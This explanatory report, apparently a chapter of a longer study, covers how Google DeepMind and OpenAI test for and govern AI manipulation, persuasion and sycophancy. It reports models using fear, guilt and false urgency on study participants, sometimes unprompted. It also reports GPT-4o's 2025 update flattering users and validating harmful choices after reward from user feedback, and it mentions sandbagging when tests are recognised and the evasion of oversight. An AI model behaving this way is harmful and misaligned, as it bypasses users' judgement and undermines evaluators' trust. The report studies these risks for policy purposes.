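It also considered early results from a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which randomly assigned novices to attempt laboratory tasks either with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet. The 2023 framework had recommended this kind of human interaction test. Google DeepMind's revised safety framework of September 2025 also paid more attention to the extra harm a model might cause in the world and less to its capabilities in isolation. Google had begun using sociotechnical methods in its release process, but the clearest examples were in weapons testing, not in the section on ethics.

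Because Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind kept safeguards in place and did additional testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 3.1-point loss on image safety led to a manual check, but the card gives no score that would have required further action. What counts as reaching a threshold can also change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, under an assessment that Google DeepMind had since recalibrated.

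In its framework report, Google DeepMind based its decision to release Gemini 3 Pro on the finding that the model had reached no critical capability level. It added in brackets that the decision was also in line with its "general responsibility and safety practices". Apart from the child safety threshold, the model card does not specify any result under those practices that would have stopped the launch.

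The October 2026 documents for Gemini 4 Argon devote even more space to severe risks. Google DeepMind's safety report on the model has 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and seven on cyberattacks, and each chapter has its own section on independent outside testing. The weapons chapter also covers whether the model recognised it was being tested and deliberately did badly. Page counts are a crude measure of influence, partly because judgements about weapons need long explanations. The longest misuse chapter, at 15 pages, is about harmful manipulation, which the 2023 framework had placed beside emotional dependence as a threat to human autonomy.

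## Google DeepMind makes manipulation a frontier risk

About two years after publishing the three-layer framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks. The Frontier Safety Framework still did not cover emotional dependence.

### From a taxonomy to a threshold

In April 2024, Seliem El-Sayed, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues published *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI*, which classified the ways an AI system could manipulate someone. The group included the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Daniel Susser, as well as AI alignment researchers from Google DeepMind.

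*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction central to this work, between rational persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what people believe or do. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and leaves them to judge, while manipulation gets around their judgement, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

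Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a sleeping tablet to a tired father. Listing the trial results and side effects would be rational persuasion. Warning him that he will crash the car with his children inside unless he orders tonight would be manipulation through fear and false urgency, two tactics in the taxonomy.

Manipulation can do harm in two ways. The father suffers what the researchers call process harm as soon as the chatbot tries to bypass his judgement, even if he buys nothing. If he buys the tablets and they make him ill, he also suffers outcome harm.

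Google DeepMind added the manipulation threshold in September 2025, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as a way of putting the company's manipulation research into practice. A model reaches the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) keeps the same wording.

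The threshold is much narrower than the taxonomy. It covers only misuse, where someone uses the model to harm others, and it leaves out process harm. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explained that the framework focuses on outcomes because it is about capabilities. The father who was frightened but bought nothing would not count, and one who fell ill would count only as part of harm on a far larger scale.

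Google DeepMind calls the threshold "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that it may change the threshold substantially. No other critical capability level in version 3.1 has this label. A model that reached the level would still need safeguards, a safety case and internal approval before external release, as it would for weapons. The recommended security against theft of the model is also the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind decided against more expensive security partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

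Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for weapons and for a model's ability to evade human oversight, but not for manipulation, though Google DeepMind may add more. A fraud that took the savings of several thousand pensioners might well be significant without being severe, but it is hard to be sure because the framework does not explain how to distinguish significant harm from severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the same weakness in the levels for weapons.

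### A possible push from Europe

European regulation may have influenced the decision too. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, came out in July 2025, two months before the threshold. Signatories must assess their most capable models for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google is a signatory, and these risks closely match the areas in its framework. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, another signatory, similarly has sections on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

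The definitions are also similar. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the AI Act and the Code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act bans "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

This evidence is circumstantial. Google DeepMind was studying manipulation more than a year before the Code came out, and Flynn and colleagues do not mention the Code. The Code also did not require companies to deal with manipulation in their main safety frameworks. OpenAI signed it too, but had removed persuasion from its framework that April. OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote separate documents to meet their legal obligations, while Google DeepMind apparently did not, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If Google wanted its safety framework to meet those obligations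 too, it had a stronger reason to include manipulation. The Code would also help explain why Google DeepMind set a threshold for manipulation but not for bias or dependence, which its researchers had also studied.

### Nine experiments

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its full study of whether a model can manipulate people. Its authors included El-Sayed and Laura Weidinger, who had led the work on the three-layer framework. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

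Participants first rated their view of a topic from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of information cards, and the others discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges. Everyone received a one-sided case, because the researchers chose cards that favoured one option and told the model to argue for one.

The people who talked to the model were in two groups, and in both the model had a hidden goal. With "explicit steering", the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. With "non-explicit steering", they gave it no instructions to manipulate and told it not to deceive the participant or make things up. The first setup resembles a fraudster programming a chatbot to frighten people, while the second is closer to a business telling its chatbot which product to push.

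Afterwards participants gave their view again. If someone had started on the model's side and moved further in that direction, for example from 60 to 90, the researchers counted a strengthened belief. If someone had crossed the midpoint to the model's side, they counted a reversed one. They then tested whether people would act on their views:

- In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. The group was fictitious, and the researchers stopped participants from leaving the browser window to check.
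- In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser about using the same strategy with their own money, and stake a real bonus of about $1 on it.
- In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleep aid that might leave them groggy and a slower one with less risk. They could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

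The table shows where Akbulut and colleagues found statistically significant differences, with the three countries combined.

| Subject | Strengthened belief | Reversed belief | Petition or adviser | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chat groups above the cards | Both chat groups above the cards | Both chat groups above the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both chat groups above the cards, explicit steering highest | Both chat groups above the cards | No clear difference | Both chat groups above the cards |
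| Health | Non-explicit steering below the cards | Explicit steering above both other groups | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Google's safety training may have made it stiffer on medical subjects, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They were written as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more appealing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Because the model was compared with the cards, more persuasive cards made it look less effective, which explains part of the difference between subjects.

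In finance, the researchers suggest that a conversation may have helped people understand the technical details better than cards could. If a saver asks the model what "volatility" means, gets a clear answer and moves money into the risky fund, the experiment counts the move as a success for the model, although teaching may have influenced her as much as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effects of honest argument. A third chat group, talking to a model with no hidden goal, would have helped to separate those effects from the effects of manipulation.

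Results also varied by country on every measure in every topic. Indian results differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most UK–US comparisons showed no significant difference. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views or commit money, even though their beliefs strengthened less. Americans were more likely than Britons to become firmer in their policy views and to donate. A company that tested only British users could badly misjudge the effect on Indian users.

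### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

The researchers also wanted to know how often the model used manipulative tactics. They looked for eight from the taxonomy:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- turning people against another group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

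A second AI model searched for these tactics in the policy conversations, after the team had compared its judgements with those of human raters.

The model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its replies with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering, so a model with something to promote sometimes manipulated people without being told to. Yet people in the explicit-steering group were no more likely than those in the non-explicit group to change their minds about policy, sign the petition or donate.

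One reason may be that some tactics backfire. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, perhaps because they noticed the pressure and resented it. They were more likely to agree when it maligned another group or encouraged them to doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may also have turned to guilt when participants were already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

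Ordinary argument may also have accounted for most of the persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments by other researchers, which found that AI models changed political opinions mainly by supplying a lot of facts. If that happened here too, adding threats and flattery to a well-informed case would make little difference.

Software can count manipulative tactics in thousands of simulated conversations before a launch, whereas an experiment with people needs recruitment, payment and ethical review. The researchers had hoped the count could serve as an early warning of real influence, but the two measures did not move together. A lab that wants to know whether a new model changes people's minds therefore still has to test it on people. Simulated users are also a poor substitute because the model used more manipulative tactics with them than with real participants.

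### The verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind had already used an earlier version of this method to assess Gemini 3 Pro before its release in November 2025. The company recruited 610 people. Some read flashcards, and the others talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The company compared Gemini 3 Pro with the flashcards and with the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

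Both models were more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but there was no statistically significant difference between the two models. Google DeepMind said the results were not near the alert threshold and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical capability level. It does not give a number for the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how wide the margin was. It also does not show how a change in the odds of signing a petition translates into harm "at severe scale".

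The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is limited evidence of safety. The framework defines additional harm relative to having no generative AI, and both models had an effect by that standard. An experiment with 610 people can also miss a small improvement, and successive small improvements could add up to a large one.

The published results came only from UK participants, and the actions tested were petitions and donations, as in the later policy experiments. By the following March, the same research programme had found that results from one country or subject do not reliably predict results in another, and that Gemini 3 Pro was most effective in finance. The company may have had unpublished results from other subjects or countries, but the evidence it published for the verdict was narrow by its own researchers' standards.

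Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made the model more effective, and promised to keep monitoring the behaviour and to explore further safeguards. It based its verdict mainly on the experiment with people, because the threshold concerns misuse. Under the taxonomy, more manipulation means more harm whether or not the manipulation works, but the increase had no visible effect on the release.

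Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. But when the research organisation FAR.AI tested models in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several competitors tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories almost every time a user asked. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and Gemini had worsened.

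For Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind again assessed manipulation against the threshold. The safety report's section on misuse safeguards includes tests for cyberattacks and weapons but none for manipulation. General protections, such as action against abusive accounts, could still apply.

Google also released Argon in stages, but in response to cybersecurity concerns. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that selected cyber defenders would get it first. About two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

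### Paid participants and small stakes

Giving up a dollar for an imaginary supplement does a participant little harm, but the researchers could not ethically risk more. Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video that explained the deception and had to pass a quiz on it.

The small stakes in the experiments could distort the results in either direction. People may easily change their minds about a supplement they have just heard of, and resist much longer when their pension is at stake. But a real manipulator could work on one person for months and exploit her debts or her divorce. The experiments measured views immediately after a single conversation, so they cannot show whether the changes lasted. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour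 in these controlled conditions may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

An experiment with doctors suggests that the weak effect in health is not reassuring. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians to make decisions about anonymised cases in neurocritical care, their own field, with help from an AI model. Without knowing it, each physician used the model under two sets of instructions, one that had it steer them towards correct choices and one that had it steer them towards harmful ones. They made harmful decisions 2% of the time under the first set and 49% of the time under the second. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the second set, 141 reported noticing nothing unusual.

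The participants in that study were experts, the subject was serious, and the study compared a model that helped its user with the same model working against its user. This comparison isolates the effect of the hidden goal better than a comparison with information cards can. However, no patients were at risk there either, and the model may not have been a Gemini model.

Akbulut and colleagues tested only text conversations between one person and the model. They did not study propagandists who use a model to write thousands of posts, or manipulation in companionship, romance and mental health, where users may be more vulnerable. According to King, Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images, and is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

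### A formal route for a narrow kind of harm

Manipulation meets most of the conditions for integration. Google DeepMind tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development and used the results in the assessment on which it based the release. It had also defined in advance what capability would be unacceptable, though only in words. Researchers with a background in ethics supplied the method for a catastrophic-risk test, even though the review councils are separate.

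There is much less evidence that the results changed anything. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind kept extra safeguards in place. For manipulation, the company released the model and promised more research. That may have been right if the danger was low, and a threshold can be useful even if no model has reached it yet. But because none has, nobody outside the company has seen how Google would respond to a bad result on manipulation.

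Limiting the risk to severe harm also excludes many of the harms that made manipulation an ethical concern. Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. If a brokerage told its chatbot to favour a risky fund and a million customers each lost £100 as a result, the total loss would be £100 million, but no customer would have suffered a disaster and the brokerage might have broken no law. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind would consider this misuse, or consider the harm severe. A tracked capability level for manipulation, like the one it created for weapons, would give its reviewers a reason to consider such cases before a launch.

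## OpenAI takes persuasion out of its catastrophic-risk framework

OpenAI began treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk almost two years before Google DeepMind set its threshold for manipulation. It stopped in April 2025, after rating several models one level below the point at which it had promised not to release them.

### Four levels of persuasive ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people.

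The concern about persuasion was mainly that models could make it cheap. A good canvasser can talk to perhaps twenty households in an evening, and a polished podcast takes a team days to make. A model could produce content at any level of persuasiveness up to its own for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore defined each risk level by the kind of human persuasion that would become cheap.

| Level | What the model can match or do | What OpenAI could do with it |
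|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a talk with an ordinary person | Release it |
| High | A "country-wide change agent", able to affect elections dramatically | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Only work that makes it safer |

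The last column depended on the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a highly persuasive model if safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The framework describes a hypothetical case in which a newly trained model scores high and the testers report this to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff that advises OpenAI's leaders. The company protects the model from theft by foreign disinformation groups and adds safeguards until the score falls to medium. The chief executive makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. On paper, a largely political harm could stop a launch just as a bioweapons result could.

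A medium rating did not require OpenAI to delay a model, restrict it or add any particular safeguard. The company later dropped the low and medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work.

### From human participants to simulated ones

OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested testing persuasion through long-term conversations with a digital "friend", to see whether a model changed political beliefs more than a real person did. Other proposed tests would measure whether a model could get people to donate money, install a browser extension or give their passwords to a fake website.

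The tests of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, came fairly close to this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, participants gave their opinions on political topics after reading the model's articles or chatting with it, and OpenAI compared the effects with those of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall but did better in three of twelve comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, this put GPT-4o's text just inside the medium level. OpenAI rated every other category low, so the model's overall medium rating was due to persuasion alone.

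OpenAI tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people, in US states where the Senate race was not close. The model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips of a human speaker, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. Both effects were close to zero a week later, and OpenAI rated the voice version low risk. Google DeepMind's later experiments on manipulation were much larger but had no such follow-up.

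OpenAI also rated o1, a late-2024 model that reasons at length before answering, as medium risk for persuasion. By then it was using a test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, for a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, explains the method. Models wrote replies to existing posts, such as one arguing that guests should always remove their shoes. Human raters then scored how convincing these replies were from 1 to 5, along with persuasive replies written by people.

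Raters would find a reply from a model at the 80th percentile more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply 80% of the time. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored at the 38th percentile. The models in the deep research comparison scored between the 80th and 90th, and OpenAI regarded anything above the 95th as far better than humans. But the people who wrote the original posts never saw the models' replies, so the test didn't show whether those replies would have changed their minds.

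Two other tests involved no people. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without arousing suspicion. These were the only persuasion tests in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* of February 2025. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, often by asking for just two or three dollars, and won the word game 72% of the time. Both rates were the highest of any model compared, and OpenAI again rated persuasion risk medium.

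Such games are easy enough to repeat with every new model, but success at tricking GPT-4o is weak evidence that a model could persuade voters. Nor could any of these tests show whether a model had reached the high level, because writing Reddit replies and winning small donations are too unlike changing a country's politics. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in the GPT-4.5 system card, writing that it was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion also depends on how people personalise content, spread it widely and repeat it over time.

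The ratings had little visible effect on releases. The GPT-4.5 card lists safeguards against persuasion, including training on political persuasion tasks and investigations of suspected influence campaigns, though a medium rating did not require them. In February 2025, persuasion briefly seemed to be the reason OpenAI was not offering the deep research model to outside developers. OpenAI then said it had worded its paper incorrectly and that the two were unrelated, according to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn’t bringing deep research to its API just yet*.

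### Five criteria and a slanted chatbot

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced its catastrophic-risk framework with one that no longer tracks persuasion. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

To illustrate the criteria, suppose a company builds a popular news chatbot on an OpenAI model and tells it to favour one party whenever someone asks about taxes or schools. Over two years, the chatbot talks to ten million voters. If it changes the votes of one in a hundred, it has changed 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

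| Criterion | What it requires | The slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to a severe harm | The path to a changed election is clear, but the path from there to mass deaths or economic ruin is not |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, because one conversation in a study says little about two years of use |
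| Severe | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Fails, unless the new government goes on to cause such a disaster |
| Net new | Impossible in 2021 at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Probably passes, since ten million personal conversations would have needed an army of canvassers |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Probably fails, because the influence is gradual and voters can remove a government later |

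The third criterion excludes harm to democracy itself, because a distorted election has no death toll and no obvious monetary cost. It also excludes most discrimination, since a thousand unfair rejections by a hiring tool do not count as injuries under the criterion. The fifth excludes many harms that are large but slow. If a model helped employers eliminate jobs worth $300 billion a year in wages, that might count as severe economic damage, but it would happen over several years, and governments could respond with retraining and benefits.

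Persuasion can still cause sudden harm. If a model convinced enough depositors in one afternoon that several sound banks were about to fail, the panic might meet all five criteria, except perhaps measurability. The criteria are therefore a good reason to exclude the slanted chatbot but a weaker reason to exclude all persuasion.

OpenAI did not publicly assess persuasion against each criterion. It said that the framework covered only risks meeting its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion. The severity threshold had hardly changed since the 2023 version, which included persuasion. Both versions used the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, and "many individuals" became "thousands of people". The larger change was to require that a risk be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

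OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) named three places where the company would deal with persuasion instead:

- the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which forbids using them to manipulate political views
- limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying
- investigations into misuse, including covert influence campaigns.

### The case for using other tools

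A capability threshold works best when testers can find a dangerous ability before launch and engineers can then block it. Biological weapons suit this approach. Very few people need to know how to grow a particular pathogen, so OpenAI can train a model to refuse to explain it and can monitor for anyone who keeps asking.

Harmful and beneficial persuasion rely on the same skill, so there is no equivalent of a pathogen recipe for a model to withhold. A model that can write a dishonest campaign leaflet can also write a charity appeal or a letter persuading a frightened patient to have an operation. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A company that made its models less persuasive in general would lose these beneficial uses too.

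The harm also depends heavily on factors outside the model. OpenAI judged that deep research wrote impressive arguments but was too slow and expensive for mass propaganda, so a propagandist would probably prefer something cheaper. A campaign also needs accounts, an audience and time, and investigators can see some of these only after launch. An AI safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that relying on the company's terms of service seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

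The reasoning behind Google DeepMind's three-layer framework supports this view, because a test in which two models play a con game is very far removed from society. OpenAI added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It pointed to its work on an industry standard for recording where images and videos come from, and to its support for state laws on the subject. It also argued that a high bar keeps attention on the worst dangers, and said other parts of its safety work cover less severe ones.

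### What the critics objected to

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the original framework. He accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI could deal with medium-level persuasion, but objected to dropping the higher levels. He argued that no public information campaign would help much against a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and that a preparedness policy is meant to watch for such a model before it exists.

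Mowshowitz also challenged the fifth criterion. He agreed that it made sense to leave out harms that people can repair once they notice them, but argued that persuasion can remove the wish to repair them. In the chatbot example, the 100,000 voters would believe they had made up their own minds, and many would defend the result. At the extreme, a model might persuade its testers that it was not dangerous.

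There was little evidence of such powerful persuasion in April 2025. GPT-4o's voice had been less persuasive than a human one, and its effect had nearly disappeared within a week. But this is a better reason to say that models had not reached the high level than to abolish the level. OpenAI had also created a set of "research categories" for risks that could contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria, including some that nobody could yet measure rigorously. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there. Persuasion seems to fit there too, especially as OpenAI had said two months earlier that it needed better ways to assess it. Under the policy, the Safety Advisory Group receives reviews of every research category and considers whether the company should change its practices. OpenAI promised to keep studying persuasion, but the framework no longer requires anyone to report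 the findings to that group.

Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. A single severity limit for the whole world cannot account for that difference. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, told them he thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk as models grew more persuasive.

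Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing them. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached a medium rating. The timing looks bad, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI was about to rate a model high, and GPT-4.5 got the same rating as GPT-4o. Since OpenAI had published no test for the high level, outsiders could not tell how close its models were to it.

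Former staff were less concerned with persuasion. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was referring to tests of fine-tuned models. Overall, he was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework.

### Monitoring instead of testing

OpenAI brought manipulation back into its policies in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law. The document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and gives election interference as an example. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the catastrophic-risk framework does, and counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

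For each of the other three risks, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes in three tiers what a more dangerous model could do, but the section on manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", the same word Google DeepMind uses for its manipulation threshold, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It promises to publish details of its risk assessments in system cards, but a card could satisfy this policy without any persuasion score. The older framework, which doesn't track persuasion, remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026).

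Monitoring can reveal things that the earlier tests missed. OpenAI's investigators look for accounts that use its models in covert campaigns, close them and publish their findings. In its first report, in May 2024, OpenAI described five campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased their audiences. OpenAI later observed that the campaigns it detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a test based on single replies to Reddit posts cannot measure. These findings come from real campaigns and support the view that a lack of fluent writing rarely limits propagandists.

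However, investigators can report only the campaigns they catch, and by then some of the material has usually reached the public. They can also see what an account asks the model to write more easily than they can find out what readers later believe. OpenAI could close the account of the company behind the slanted chatbot, but it would have no account to close if a model leaned towards one party because of its training rather than anyone's instructions. The Model Spec might forbid that behaviour, but OpenAI would need to test the model to discover it.

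OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets capability levels for cybersecurity but not for persuasion, which the company stopped tracking. In August 2026, after a few days of testing an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the framework, OpenAI must specify adequate safeguards before it develops a model at the critical level any further. A similar jump in Astra's ability to persuade would not have triggered this requirement.

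## OpenAI, flattery and emotional reliance: a societal harm becomes a release test

Ten days after removing persuasion from its catastrophic-risk framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It withdrew the update within days and promised that such behaviour could block future launches. It has since added emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, to its standard safety tests. OpenAI had been studying such attachment before the update.

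### Two studies of emotional use

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional lives. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to analyze more than three million conversations, so nobody had to read them. The software looked for 25 signs of emotional use, such as a user asking for comfort or ChatGPT calling someone "honey".

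The team focused on people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Among about 6,000 of them who spoke mostly English, the majority showed most of the signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this group. Most heavy users' emotional use stayed level or fell over the three months, but it rose for a small number. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the rise.

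The second study was a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished. People were randomly assigned to versions of the product. About a third used text, a third heard a professional and rather distant voice, and a third heard a warmer one. Within each group, some people received a personal topic every day, some received an impersonal one, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. This made nine conditions of about 109 people each.

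Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use that interferes with daily life. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and compulsive use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, but the heaviest user averaged almost 28.

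The type of chatbot had smaller effects. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than those who used text, by an estimated 0.11 points for the warm voice and 0.07 for the distant one on a scale from 1 to 5. This advantage faded with longer use, and people who spent a long time with the distant voice socialised less than those who spent as long with text. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were also associated with more dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that these people may have come to rely on ChatGPT for advice and decisions.

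The researchers randomly assigned which voice people heard, but not how long they talked. People who had less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT more, so isolation may have led to heavy use as well as resulting from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday season could also explain why participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised less. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

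The trial helped explain a pattern in the usage data. In a separate sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. When the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, however, voice did not produce more emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues concluded that people looking for an emotional connection tend to choose voice. A company with only the usage data might have blamed the voice feature and restricted it, without helping heavy users of text.

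### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he feels well and plans to stop taking his blood pressure tablets. A sycophantic reply would praise him for listening to his body, while an honest one would urge him to ask his doctor first, since the tablets may be why he feels well.

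The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, gave answers of the second kind. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to post-training, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each signal determines what the model learns.

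The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older signals give the honest reply about the tablets 8 points and the flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 4 and 9. If feedback counts for a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.6 to 5.4. If it counts for half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7 to 6. OpenAI believes that something similar happened, and that several changes that had each looked good combined to weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases.

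In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user might give a thumbs-up to advice about his tablets today and become ill next year, but the rating would not record the illness.

### Why OpenAI launched the update

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
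| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious people, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model feels helpful and respectful | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
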